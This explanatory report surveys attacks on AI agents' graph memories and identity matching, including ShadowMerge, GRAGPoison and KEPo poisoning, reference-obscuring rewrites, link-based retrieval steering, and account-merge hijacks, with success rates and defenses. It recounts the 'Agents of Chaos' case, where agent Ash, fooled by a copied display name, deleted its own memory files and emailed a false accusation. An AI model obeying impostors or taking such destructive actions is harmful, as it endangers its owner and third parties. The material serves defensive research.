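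The attacker in this study can edit a small part of a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia page, but can't see the graph or the model's parameters. For each chunk, the attacker has a language model list which expressions refer to which entity and propose small rewrites that obscure those connections. The rewrites targeted three kinds of reference:

- **Pronouns.** The model replaced them with vague noun phrases.
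- **Descriptions.** It made phrases such as "the company" slightly ambiguous.
- **Names.** It changed their form, so that two mentions no longer looked alike.

The attacker then extracts entities and relations from each rewrite to see how much they changed, and uses the results to choose one rewrite per chunk.

Wen and colleagues tested this on the Wikipedia article about the Russo-Ukrainian War and on *The Little Prince*, using Microsoft's GraphRAG and a similar system called LightRAG. For comparison, they tried an attack that replaces words with synonyms without targeting references. The graph figures in the table are for the war article.

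| Measure | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original text | 95% | 90% |
| Correct answers, synonyms replaced | 85% | 85% |
| Correct answers, references altered | 50% | 45% |
| Entities before and after altering references | 347 and 327 | 436 and 405 |
| Relations before and after | 379 and 390 | 388 and 378 |
| Original entities that remained | 56% | 43% |
| Original relations that remained | 28% | 14% |

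The researchers report changing 60 of the article's 134,072 words, or less than 0.05%. Their totals look more like character counts, since they give *The Little Prince* 94,496 words and the English version has fewer than 20,000. They changed 32 words in the book, so the true share there is probably still only about two words in a thousand.

The large fall in accuracy was measured on a small test. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions per document, so a drop of 45 percentage points means about 9 to 14 more wrong answers. People checked the questions, and a language model judged the answers. The questions required information from several parts of the text, so they depended heavily on the connections that the attack was meant to break.

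The number of entities fell in both systems, but it should have risen if the edits had only caused false splits. In Microsoft's system, more than four of the original relations disappeared for every word changed. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the attack, because a language model can extract different entities from the same text on different runs. This variation is less likely to explain the drop in accuracy, since the synonym test also required a new graph and accuracy stayed at 85%.

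Three defenses missed nearly all the altered chunks. A filter for improbable wording found 4% of them, a check that compared each chunk's meaning with the original found 6%, and a language model shown examples of clean and altered text found 10%. For each defense, at least 88% of the chunks it flagged were clean.

These methods examine one passage at a time, but the damage appears when the software connects them. The third defense had both versions of the text, so an ordinary file comparison would have shown every changed word. On a page that many people edit, an operator would still have to decide which innocent-looking changes matter. Comparing the old and new graphs might help if the software builds nearly the same graph each time from unchanged text.

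An outsider usually can't edit messages that an agent has already stored, but can choose how to refer to people in new ones. If someone consistently writes "the consultant" instead of Maya's name, the extraction step may create a separate entity. The agent would then miss the facts in those messages when it looks up Maya, even though all of them are true.

### Descriptions that share most of their words

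Some matchers are hard to trick into a split with a single conflicting detail, but that makes them easier to trick into a merge. *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching* (2024) tested whether small trained models relied too much on the words shared by two descriptions. Researchers took 300 pairs of descriptions and made the smallest changes that would turn a match into a non-match.

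Models trained in the ordinary way changed their answer to "no match" for 71 of the 300 pairs. Models also trained on explanations written by a larger language model did so for 164, but still got the other 136 wrong.

Alice's wrong phone number might therefore fail to separate her records, since most of the words would still agree. An impersonator could exploit the same weakness by copying most of her description and changing only the delivery address. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may make this mistake less often. But Han and colleagues found in 2026 that recent models also accepted many wrong records when given a large profile, so larger models alone haven't solved the problem.

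### An account that the attacker opens first

Websites merge records too, when a visitor who already seems to have an account signs in another way. Many let people either choose a password or sign in through an identity provider such as Google. If the email address is the same, the site may treat the two accounts as one. Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022), in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, describe how an attacker can prepare for this before the victim has ever used the site:

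1. The attacker opens an account with the victim's email address and a password of the attacker's choice. The site may send a confirmation email, but the victim ignores it.
2. Weeks or months later, the victim joins the site through Google. The site finds an account with the same address and merges the new login into it.
3. The victim uses the account normally. The attacker can sign in at any time with the original password.

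The match function correctly finds that the addresses are identical, but it is a mistake to treat an address that someone has merely typed in as equal to one that Google has confirmed. As with the copied birthdates in voter records, a match proves little if anyone could have supplied the field. In this attack the false record comes first, so the site adds the victim's real login to an account the attacker already controls.

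Between January and June 2021, the researchers examined the 150 most popular websites and could test 75 of them, using only accounts they had created themselves. At least 35 of those 75 were vulnerable to one or more of five attacks, with 56 flaws in all. In each attack, the attacker leaves something in the account that still works after the victim starts using the account.

| What the attacker leaves in the account | Services tested | Vulnerable |
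|---|---|---|
| A password, before the victim signs in through an identity provider | 54 | 13 |
| A login from an identity provider that doesn't check email addresses | 3 | 1 |
| An extra way to sign in, such as the attacker's own phone number | 49 | 12 |
| A session that stays open after the victim resets the password | 74 | 19 |
| An unfinished request to change the email address | 72 | 11 |

Only the attacks in the first two rows depend on the site merging two accounts. In the other three, the victim finds that an account already exists, assumes they opened it at some point, and resets the password.

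Zoom was vulnerable to both merge attacks. It verified the email address for free accounts but not for paid ones, so an attacker could open a paid account in someone else's name. When the victim later signed up, Zoom appeared to be creating a new account. The attacker could then record the victim's meetings, read chats and impersonate the victim. Zoom rated both reports as high severity and fixed the flaws.

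Sudhodanan and Paverd say that their sample doesn't represent all websites. They expect popular sites to put more effort into preventing such attacks, so the rate across all websites may be higher. They also reported every flaw to the companies, so some of the 35 services have probably improved since 2021.

The main fix is to make people prove they control an email address before they can use the account. Many sites already sent a confirmation email but let people use the account before they confirmed. The site also has to repeat the check whenever the address changes. Otherwise, an attacker can confirm their own address and then replace it with the victim's.

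Before merging two accounts, a site should make the user prove control of both. If the victim signs in through Google and an account with a password already exists, the site should ask for that password or require a reset. A reset should also close all open sessions, cancel any pending change of email address, and ask the user which other phone numbers and logins to keep. Some sites avoided the problem by letting several accounts share an email address and never merging them.

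Instagram held that users should check their own profiles for unfamiliar phone numbers. Maya can't do the same with the studio's agent, because she doesn't see what it has stored about her. Suppose a stranger is the first to mention "Maya Chen" to the agent, and gives a false email address for her. If the memory matches on names, it will attach later facts about the real Maya to the entity it created from the stranger's message, which already contains the false address. None of the four products described earlier asks the person concerned to confirm a match.

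### A username that changed when processed twice

Faulty canonicalization can also join two accounts. *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, published by Spotify in 2013, describes an incident from some years earlier. A user wrote on the company's support forum that he and a friend could take over any account. The forum manager challenged him to prove it, and within minutes the manager's account had a new playlist and a new password.

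Spotify let people choose usernames with capital letters and unusual characters. To prevent confusion, it converted each one into a canonical username, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" counted as the same name. Such a conversion should be idempotent, meaning that applying it again changes nothing. Lower-casing is idempotent, since "bigbird" in lower case is still "bigbird".

Spotify's function didn't have it for certain characters that look like small raised capitals. The first application turned them into ordinary capitals, and the second turned those into lower case. The attack used the difference:

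1. The attacker registered "bigbird" in raised capitals. Spotify applied the function once and got "BIGBIRD". No account had that canonical name, so it accepted the registration.
2. The attacker asked for a password reset. Spotify again got "BIGBIRD" and sent the link to the attacker's own email address.
3. The attacker opened the link and chose a password. This time the software applied the function to the already converted name, got "bigbird", and changed the password of the person who owned that account.

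Every check returned a reasonable result for the name it received. The accounts remained separate in the database, but the software treated them as the same account for one step.

The function came from an outside library written for an older version of Unicode. It rejected newer characters, as intended, until a Python update removed the error that had stopped them. Spotify hadn't changed its own rule for matching names. The company suspended new registrations for a few hours, then accepted only usernames that were already in canonical form, which would have excluded even "BigBird". The permanent fix was to run the function twice and reject any name for which the two results differed. Only a handful of accounts had been taken over, and they were easy to find because the attackers' canonical names were incorrect.

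An agent's memory may normalize a name when it stores a message, when it searches for an entity and when it merges duplicates. If these steps use different functions, or one that isn't idempotent, the same name can resolve to different people at different times. A developer can test for idempotence as Spotify did, by normalizing each name twice and checking that the second pass doesn't change it.

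Canonicalization can also do too little. Leister, in *Create countermeasure against "Unicode forgery"*, reported that someone had registered the name "admin" on a Prosody chat server with a Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin one. The software treated the two names as different, but they looked the same to users, so a false split in the database led people to make a false merge. Prosody's developers later marked the problem as fixed. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* refers readers to Spotify's case and to a standard with recommended protections.

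The same substitution would affect Graphiti's published matching rule. If a Cyrillic letter replaced the first "a" in "Maya Chen", the two names would look identical to the studio's owner, but the exact-name check would fail. The two spellings share four of their eight distinct three-character runs, a similarity of 0.5, and an automatic match requires 0.9. Graphiti would then leave the decision to the language model, which would also receive whatever else the sender had written.

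### A stranger with the owner's name

A false merge is especially dangerous when one of the two people is the agent's owner, because the agent then takes orders from the other person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to an agent called Ash. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. They had email accounts, used Discord and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Ash used the Kimi K2.5 model and kept its memory and instructions in text files that it could edit.

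A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was still the earlier requester's, and refused again.

Next, the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as Chris based only on the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down the system and deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings, character description and conversation records. The researcher also changed the agent's name and gave administrator access to someone else.

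Discord's user IDs are the same in every channel, so Ash could still see the impostor's ID in the new channel, but it had no stored ID for Chris there to compare it with. In the first channel, Ash could recognize the impostor only because it had already seen that ID under another name. A stranger who used Chris's name from the start might have deceived Ash there too, though the researchers didn't report such a test.

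Shapira and colleagues recommend putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that it applies in every channel. The ID then serves as a fixed identifying field, so a copied display name no longer counts as proof. This works within Discord, but the same agent also receives email and may use other services, each with its own identifiers. On some of these services, an outsider may be able to copy every identifier.

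The experiment shows that an agent can use the right evidence in one conversation and ignore it in the next, but it involved only one agent, so it can't show how often such impersonation would succeed. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to pose as Chris again and told Ash that a named man was planning to harm its owner. On the researcher's instructions, Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because of an unrelated suspension, but several recipients of the email were asking about it within minutes. If Ash had saved the accusation with a note of its source, the note would probably have named Chris.

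## ShadowMerge: a false relation attached to the right entity

An agent can identify everyone correctly and still store a false fact about the right person. Suppose everyone at the design studio shares one agent, and a freelancer with an ordinary account gives it a false address for Maya Chen's contracts. The agent stores the claim under the same relation as her real address. When a colleague later asks the agent to send Maya a contract, it may use the false address.

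In May 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that an attack of this kind, ShadowMerge, succeeded in 93.8% of their tests.

### Two values on one relation

The anchor is the entity that a question leads the software to look up, which here is Maya. A relation channel is the set of relation labels around an anchor that the memory treats as equivalent or retrieves together, such as "receives contracts at" and "has delivery address". Write the true relation as (*a*, *r*⁺, *v*⁺), for the anchor, the label and the value. A false relation (*a*, *r*⁻, *v*⁻) is a channel-aligned conflict if

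*r*⁻ ∈ *C*ₐ(*r*⁺) and *v*⁻ ≠ *v*⁺,

where *C*ₐ(*r*⁺) is the channel that contains the true label. In other words, the two relations share an entity and have equivalent labels but give different values.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a question from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. A user asks whether raising nitric oxide is crucial for the time-dependent effects of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. The correct answer is yes, but the attacker wants the agent to answer no. Nitric oxide is the anchor, and the attacker gets the memory to store a relation labeled "not crucial" next to the true one. The contradiction here is in the label, so the attack depends on the memory placing "crucial" and "not crucial" in the same channel. The false relation ranked first in the search results, and the agent answered no.

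Canonicalizing relation labels normally helps an agent find a fact however someone phrased it. The attack uses this process to put a false value where the agent will look for the true one. If the memory had filed the freelancer's claim under an unrelated label, a search for Maya's delivery address might have missed the claim.

Checking that a new relation is well formed doesn't catch the false one, because it has a real entity, an accepted label and a plausible value. In *Structure Is Not Security*, a conference talk about a separate attack on graph memory, Truta (2026) likewise argued that validating a graph's structure gives false assurance.

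### How the attacker chooses the relation

The attacker can't see the graph, so the method relies on public text and public models to estimate how the memory will behave. It has three stages:

1. **Anchor.** The attacker chooses an entity from the question they want the agent to get wrong. The score for each candidate is the product of three estimates: how reliably software extracts the entity, how rarely its names collide with those of other things, and how many future questions will reach it. The attack therefore favors entities that are easy to resolve.
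2. **Inscribe.** The attacker estimates which labels the memory treats as equivalent to the true relation's label, and combines one of them with a false value of the same type.
3. **Render.** A language model expresses the relation as an ordinary message. A search over many versions favors wording that the memory is likely to extract and to retrieve for the target question, but not for unrelated ones.

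Luo and colleagues replaced each stage in turn with a simpler version, using a sample of 30 anchors. Success fell from 91.3% to between 54% and 57%, whichever stage they replaced. Preparing one message with GPT-4o cost about half a cent.

### What the experiment found

The researchers built three assistants on Mem0's former open-source graph. One answered medical questions from PubMedQA, one recommended products from the shopping test WebShop, and one carried out simulated office tasks from ToolEmu. They kept only ToolEmu's high-risk tasks, such as those involving bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. GPT-5.5 ran the agents and extracted the relations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results.

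ShadowMerge was tested in 113 experiments, each with its own anchor and a fresh memory. The memory first received 20 unrelated interactions and one genuine interaction about the anchor. The attacker then sent a single message, and another user asked five questions related to the anchor and ten unrelated ones. Across all experiments, this made 565 related and 1,130 unrelated questions.

The researchers compared ShadowMerge with a plain false statement and two earlier attacks, MINJA and GRAGPoison, which they adapted to work through ordinary messages. MINJA was designed for flat memories and GRAGPoison for document graphs. The table shows the percentage of target questions on which each attack succeeded and the percentage of unrelated questions the agent still answered correctly.

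| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average | Unrelated questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 98.4 |
| Plain false statement | 35.0 | 44.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 | 97.9 |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 97.6 |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 98.3 |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 97.3 |

ShadowMerge beat the best earlier attack by 50.3 percentage points on average. The gap would probably be smaller if the earlier attacks were run in their original settings, because the researchers had to remove abilities those attacks relied on, such as adding whole documents. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only about one point, so an operator who tracked overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

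The researchers also tracked the false relation through the memory. On average, the software extracted it in 95.8% of cases, attached it to the intended anchor in 95.8%, and retrieved it for the target question in 94.8%. The first two figures are equal because merging attached every extracted relation to the intended anchor.

Once the agents had retrieved the false relation, they gave the attacker's answer about 99% of the time. The false relation was the top result in 91.6% of retrievals. These measurements don't include how often the true relation was retrieved alongside the false one, so the agents may have chosen the false value over the true one or seen only the false one.

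#### Other models, more memories and Graphiti

The attack worked with different models. In the 30-anchor sample, replacing GPT-5.5 as the agent's model raised success from 91.3% to 96.7% with DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 95.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the extraction model had a slightly larger effect, with success at 86.0% for DeepSeek and 96.0% for Gemini. With 40 unrelated interactions instead of 20, success was 90.0%.

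In a small test on Graphiti with ten ToolEmu anchors, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 92% on Mem0 for the same anchors. Graphiti extracted every false relation but attached only 80% of them to the intended entity, so in this test the failure to merge protected the agent.

#### The one defense that the researchers tested

Luo and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the attacker's message before the memory stored it. The attack's average success rate stayed at 91.3%, though it fell from 90% to 80% on WebShop and rose from 92% to 100% on ToolEmu. A faithful paraphrase keeps the entity, relation and value that the memory extracts. We can infer little from this test about other defenses. The researchers suggest checking who wrote a relation, whether it conflicts with others and which users should see it, but they didn't test these checks.

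#### Limits of the result

Several features of the experiment favored the attacker. All users shared one memory, and the attacker knew roughly what the other user would ask and always wrote last. Only one interaction supported the true fact, whereas a studio that had sent Maya 30 contracts would have far more evidence for her real address. Even the fuller memories had only about 40 background interactions. A team's agent could accumulate thousands, so more relations would compete for the ten places in the search results.

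The researchers also turned off the ordinary text memory that can accompany a Mem0 graph and told the agents to use relevant evidence from the shared graph. An agent that could also read the original messages might have noticed who had said what. The 93.8% is therefore an estimate for agents that rely heavily on a small shared graph.

It also does not apply to Mem0's redesigned memory, which replaced the open-source graph on April 14, 2026, according to codepointer's *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs*.

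### Why both values could survive

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a step for handling contradictions in its graph. The system looks for stored relations that may conflict with a new one, and a language model decides which of them are obsolete and marks those as invalid. Yet Luo and colleagues attribute the success of their attack to conflicting values that the memory left unresolved.

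One possible explanation comes from the instructions in mem7, a similar library that is not part of Mem0. They tell a language model to delete outdated or contradictory relations, but to keep a relation if the same type could have several values. For example, if Alice loves pizza and then says she also loves burgers, both facts should stay. A model following this rule could reasonably keep two addresses for Maya, because many people have two.

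Resolving the conflict might not have helped either. If the model had treated the freelancer's claim as an update, it would have marked Maya's real address invalid and left only the false one. An attacker who writes last can benefit whether the memory keeps both values or only the newer one.

### Relations that many questions share

Two attacks on document graphs also work by adding competing relations. In both, the attacker publishes text that a system such as GraphRAG will collect and turn into a graph, but can't see or edit the graph.

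*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAGPoison, the stronger of the two adapted attacks in the ShadowMerge tests. It exploits relations that several questions share. For example, "How can someone detect the malware Stuxnet?" and "How can someone mitigate it?" both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses. In the graph, Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. If an attacker adds a competing relation that names a different technique, both answers can be wrong.

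The attacker has a language model break each target question into steps and guess the relations behind it. A simple algorithm then repeatedly picks the relation that affects the most remaining questions. The attacker adds a false version of each chosen relation, along with other relations that connect the false value to more of the graph.

On four sets of about 300 questions each, GRAGPoison succeeded 76% to 96% of the time with text from GPT-4o. Each false relation affected two to four questions on average. These success rates count any wrong answer, which could include questions GraphRAG would have gotten wrong anyway. But when only a specific wrong answer counted, the attack still succeeded 74% to 95% of the time, so ordinary mistakes probably explain little of the result.

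Several tasks can also depend on the same relation in an agent's memory. Maya's employer affects who can receive her files, which contract terms apply and whom to call when she is away. One false relation about her job could cause errors in all three tasks, although none of the requests mentions her job.

### A falsehood presented as the latest step

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the false claim look like a recent development. The attack starts from a true fact that the graph probably contains. It invents an earlier event that leads up to this fact and a series of events that lead from the fact to the false claim, which is given a later date. The true fact connects the invented story to the existing graph, and the later date makes the false claim appear to have replaced the true fact.

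This approach avoids an obvious contradiction. "Maya's contracts go to Calder" conflicts with the stored address, but "Maya moved to Calder in June, so her contracts now go there" is consistent with every stored fact about the past. A system that is better at keeping facts up to date may accept this kind of false update more readily.

Chen and colleagues compared KEPo with GRAGPoison and with two attacks designed for systems that search plain text, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG. The table gives each attack's average success rate over three sets of questions. GraphRAG's local search looks for entities and relations close to the question, while its global search uses summaries of groups of entities.

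| Attack | Plain text search | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8 | 40.1 | 10.7 | 33.1 | 45.6 |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9 | 54.1 | 18.7 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5 | 53.8 | 10.7 | 49.1 | 46.9 |
| KEPo | 79.8 | 72.2 | 31.7 | 65.3 | 61.7 |

All four attacks did about equally well on plain text, but KEPo did best on every graph. With GraphRAG's local search, it succeeded on 63.1% of the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. A version that links several false stories together gained less than two points on each system.

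Much of the effect comes from the invented history. On one of the question sets, with LightRAG's local search, removing the events before and after the true fact lowered success from 63.3% to 36.6%. Liang and colleagues had already found something similar with GRAGPoison, which dates its false relations later than the true ones. Leaving out the dates lowered its success by 18.3 percentage points on average, more than leaving out any other feature of the wording that they tested.

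Success rates also vary widely with the questions, so no single percentage describes how vulnerable a graph is. In the KEPo study, GRAGPoison succeeded 80.2% of the time on one question set but 28.7% on a medical one, both with local search. In the original GRAGPoison study, it succeeded 75.8% of the time on different medical questions.

### Why ordinary poisoning did worse on graphs

Liang and colleagues also ran PoisonedRAG on plain text and on two graph systems. For questions about computer security, its success rate fell from 97.4% on plain text to 68.4% on GraphRAG. For questions about geography, it fell from 71.6% to 59.3%. A graph gave some protection, but most of these attacks still worked.

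The two studies suggest several reasons. A command such as "ignore your instructions" contains no entity or relation worth extracting, so it may never enter the graph. Attackers often copy the expected question into their text to make it rank higher, but the question doesn't form a complete relation either. If a passage contains both true and false statements, the language model that builds the graph tends to write the accurate description.

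A false statement that enters the graph may still rank too low for the agent to see it. GraphRAG ranks relations between well-connected entities higher, and an isolated false statement usually introduces an entity with few connections. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding relations that supported the false one. Adding three raised the attack's success by 40% to 60%.

The ShadowMerge experiment also suggests that ranking is the main obstacle. The earlier attacks often got false content into the memory, but the agent didn't reliably retrieve it. For GRAGPoison, retrieval succeeded 57.9% of the time, and the false relation ranked first in only 26.2% of those cases.

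This protection comes largely from the amount of true material around an entity. A document collection may mention DLL injection hundreds of times, but an agent's memory may contain Maya's address only once. A new or rarely mentioned person in that memory may therefore have less protection than a well-known subject in a document graph.

### What would have stopped the attack

Most of the simple defenses in these studies looked for suspicious text or changed its wording, and they had little effect. Rewriting the user's question lowered GRAGPoison's success by at most three points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by at most six. Chen and colleagues also tried filtering out suspicious phrases and telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but neither lowered KEPo's success by even one point. KEPo's text contains no instructions for such a filter to find.

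#### Detecting the conflict

A memory could instead compare each new relation with those already in the same channel. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that does something similar whenever it saves a new entity. The system finds the most similar stored entities and asks a language model whether the new information contradicts each one. If there is a contradiction, the system updates the old record, rejects the new information or flags both for a person to review, depending on which has the stronger or more authoritative evidence.

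Finding a conflict is easier than working out what it means. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three situations that can look the same. Maya may have moved, the old address may have been wrong, or she may use one address for contracts and another for samples. The survey warns against always keeping the newest fact. KEPo shows why, because its false stories imitate a real change such as Maya's move.

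A memory can also store the disagreement without settling it. *CALM* (2026) keeps statements as separate records unless they are exact duplicates, and scores each one separately for how strongly other statements support it and how strongly they conflict with it. It finds conflicts with fixed rules, so a persuasive message can't make a language model ignore one. It also raises the risk score of any memory that depends on a record the system has since replaced. If the freelancer's address turned out to be false, that score could help the studio find later notes that relied on it.

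In the studio example, the agent could then tell the colleague that it has two addresses and ask which to use. That would keep the contract from going to the wrong address, but the freelancer could then interrupt work by contradicting facts at random. Asking also helps only if the true fact is already in the memory, since a false address for someone new wouldn't conflict with anything.

#### Checking the writer's authority

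The colleague could settle the matter more easily if the agent also showed who had supplied each address. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes giving every memory entry a signed record of its writer, its source, a trust level and the earlier entries it came from. The signature would prove that the claim came from the freelancer's account, but the studio would still need a rule about whether a freelancer may change Maya's address.

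*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) assigns authority by broad categories of writer: information from an untrusted source can't authorize any action, information from another agent can inform but not authorize actions, and information from a user or a trusted tool can authorize actions. This would stop a stranger's web page from redirecting a contract. But the attacker in the ShadowMerge experiment is a user, so the same rule could give the false claim full authority.

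*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) limits a claim's authority to that of the least authoritative source supporting it. Before the agent uses a tool, a fixed rule compares that authority with the risk of the action, so a claim may have enough authority for a lookup but not for a purchase. If the studio gave freelancers low authority, this could stop the agent from sending the contract. It wouldn't stop a wrong answer to the nitric oxide question, because answering doesn't require a tool.

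Liang and colleagues ran the only test of source trust against any of these three attacks. They labeled the attacker's paragraphs three out of five for trustworthiness and the genuine ones five out of five. GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a much larger drop than any other defense achieved. But they assigned the labels already knowing which paragraphs were false. The model also received the labels only as text, which might not affect its output, whereas a fixed rule in the software could exclude a writer entirely.

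A developer could write such a rule for Maya's address by naming the people who may change it, perhaps Maya and the studio's owner. Claims from anyone else would wait for approval. This suits facts that clearly belong to someone, such as addresses, bank details and job titles. Facts about nitric oxide don't belong to anyone, so a medical assistant would have to judge the cited evidence instead.

#### Separating the users

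Giving each user a separate memory would have blocked ShadowMerge as tested, because the attacker and the victim would no longer share a graph. In its older documentation, Mem0 recommended that developers pass a user ID when using graph memory, and the examples there use the same ID for storing and searching. A studio that gave each person their own ID would have kept the freelancer's claim out of the colleague's results.

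However, many organizations share a memory on purpose. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that one agent often serves a whole team, and shows that sharing can cause harm even when everyone is honest. Information that is right for one user can lead to a wrong result for another if the agent ignores where it applies. For example, if a colleague asks the agent to send this week's contracts to a temporary office, the agent might use that address for everyone from then on.

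Completely separate memories would prevent this, but staff would no longer benefit from what their colleagues had told the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* lists boundaries such as the session, user, customer organization and group, which keep poisoning in the part of the memory where it began. The studio could give freelancers their own partition and have a staff member approve each fact before it reaches the shared one. A dishonest employee could still mislead colleagues in the same group. Separation also doesn't protect someone whose agent saves facts from an outsider's email, because the false relation then enters that person's own memory.

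## Graph links that change which true facts are retrieved

In the ShadowMerge attack that Luo and colleagues tested, the agent read a false relation and treated it as true. An attacker can also mislead an agent without showing it anything false, by changing which true facts it retrieves. Fei and colleagues call this selection steering in a study published in June 2026. They later revised the experiments and replaced the defense.

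An agent's memory software often uses the whole graph, including links that the model never sees, to choose which records (messages, passages and extracted facts) to retrieve. If another agent or a tool can write to the graph, it can change which records are retrieved by adding links between records that belong to someone else. Checking who wrote each retrieved record won't detect this, because the records themselves haven't changed.

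According to Zep's *Manually Updating the Graph*, a program can add up to 100 relations in one call. If the developer turns on deduplication, Zep matches the names in those relations to existing nodes. It can also merge duplicate relations and mark stored facts as invalid if new ones contradict them, so a single structural write could add links, cause merges and invalidate true facts. Fei and colleagues also mention LightRAG and a reference memory server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. That server lets every connected agent create relations.

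### How Personalized PageRank chooses passages

The main tests used HippoRAG 2, which was designed for questions that need facts from several passages (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025, *From RAG to Memory*). One example in the paper asks which county contains Erik Hort's birthplace. A search by meaning found the passage about Hort but not the one about Montebello, where he was born. HippoRAG 2 found both because it had extracted the fact that connects them. On one set of such questions, it put 90.4% of the needed passages in its top five results, compared with 76.5% for the best search by meaning alone.

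*Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) describes three kinds of link in HippoRAG 2. Relation links join entities that appear together in an extracted fact, context links join a passage to the entities in it, and synonym links join entities whose names have similar embeddings. HippoRAG 2 therefore keeps "M. Chen" and "Maya Chen" as separate nodes and adds a synonym link between them only if their embeddings are similar enough. The original *HippoRAG* (2024) set the similarity threshold at 0.8, and Fei and colleagues' tests used the same value.

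To rank passages, the software uses Personalized PageRank, a version of the method that Google developed for web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains it as a random walk with regular restarts:

1. The software finds the entities in the graph that the question is about, and starts a walk at one of them.
2. At each step, the walk jumps back to a starting entity with probability α, which was 0.5 in these tests. Otherwise it follows a random link from the current node.
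3. A passage's score is the share of steps that the walk spends there in the long run.
4. The model receives the passages with the highest scores.

As an equation, the scores *s* satisfy

*s* = α*r* + (1 − α)*P*ᵀ*s*,

where *r* gives the probability of restarting at each node and *P* the probability of moving from each node to each of its neighbors.

#### One added link

Suppose the studio's owner has told the agent three true things:

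- "Maya Chen works at Northgate Labs."
- "Northgate Labs receives contracts at 12 Mill Road."
- "Calder Freight receives contracts at 9 Dock Street."

Each passage links to every entity it names. The owner asks where to send Maya's contract, so the walk starts at Maya, and the agent reads the top two passages. A connected tool then adds one link between Maya and the passage about Calder. The table shows the scores before and after that link is added. They leave out relation links and the extra weight that HippoRAG 2 gives to passages that resemble the question.

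| Node | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maya Chen | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Passage: Maya works at Northgate | 31.1% | 15.6% |
| Northgate Labs | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Passage: Northgate's address | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Calder Freight | 0% | 4.1% |
| Passage: Calder's address | 0% | 16.6% |

Before the change, every walk that left Maya's node went to the passage about her job, and some continued to Northgate's address. Now half of the walks leaving her node go to the passage with Calder's address instead. That passage rises to first place, and Northgate's address drops from second to third. The agent learns where Maya works and where Calder receives contracts, both from true passages that the owner wrote, and it may send her contract to Dock Street.

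#### Predicting which questions are at risk

Fei and colleagues show that an operator can estimate this effect before anyone adds a link. If an attacker joins the starting entities to a chosen passage with links of weight *W*, the passage gains about

(1 − α) × Σ *s*(*e*) × *W* / (*W* + *d*(*e*)),

where the sum covers each starting entity *e*, *s*(*e*) is its score, and *d*(*e*) is the total weight of its existing links. The passage enters the results if this gain exceeds the gap between its score and that of the lowest-ranked passage the agent would otherwise read.

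In the example, the estimated gain is 0.5 × 0.578 × 1/2, or 14.4%, and the gap is only 2.2%. The actual gain is higher, 16.6%, because some walks return to Maya and cross the new link again.

By the same formula, a new link takes half the walks leaving an entity with one existing link, but only one in 21 of those leaving an entity with 20. As with ShadowMerge, people the memory has rarely mentioned may therefore have the least protection. Adding weight to the link increases its share of the walks by less and less, since that share can't exceed 100%.

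To test their predictions, the researchers built a new graph from 9,793 passages and, before attacking it, recorded which questions they expected to be vulnerable. At the lowest link weight, they predicted that the attack would change the results for 34.2% of the questions, and it changed them for 35.5%. At the highest weight, the figures were 91.0% and 94.4%. When the attack changed the results for one question but not another, the method had ranked the first as more vulnerable about 99% of the time.

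### Six links and a transfer to the wrong person

In Fei and colleagues' example of an agent that pays the wrong author, the six added links move an unrelated passage about someone called Chris Evans to the top of the results. The passage comes from a trusted source, so it passes the origin check.

The main experiments used a similar set of six links. Five ran from the question's starting entities to a wrong passage. The sixth had half their weight and joined an entity in the correct passage to an entity in the wrong one. The attacker chose a wrong passage that shared a word with the question and did not need to know how the memory ranked it. Even when no link had a weight above one, the attack changed the top five passages for 32% to 50% of the questions that HippoRAG 2 answered through its graph.

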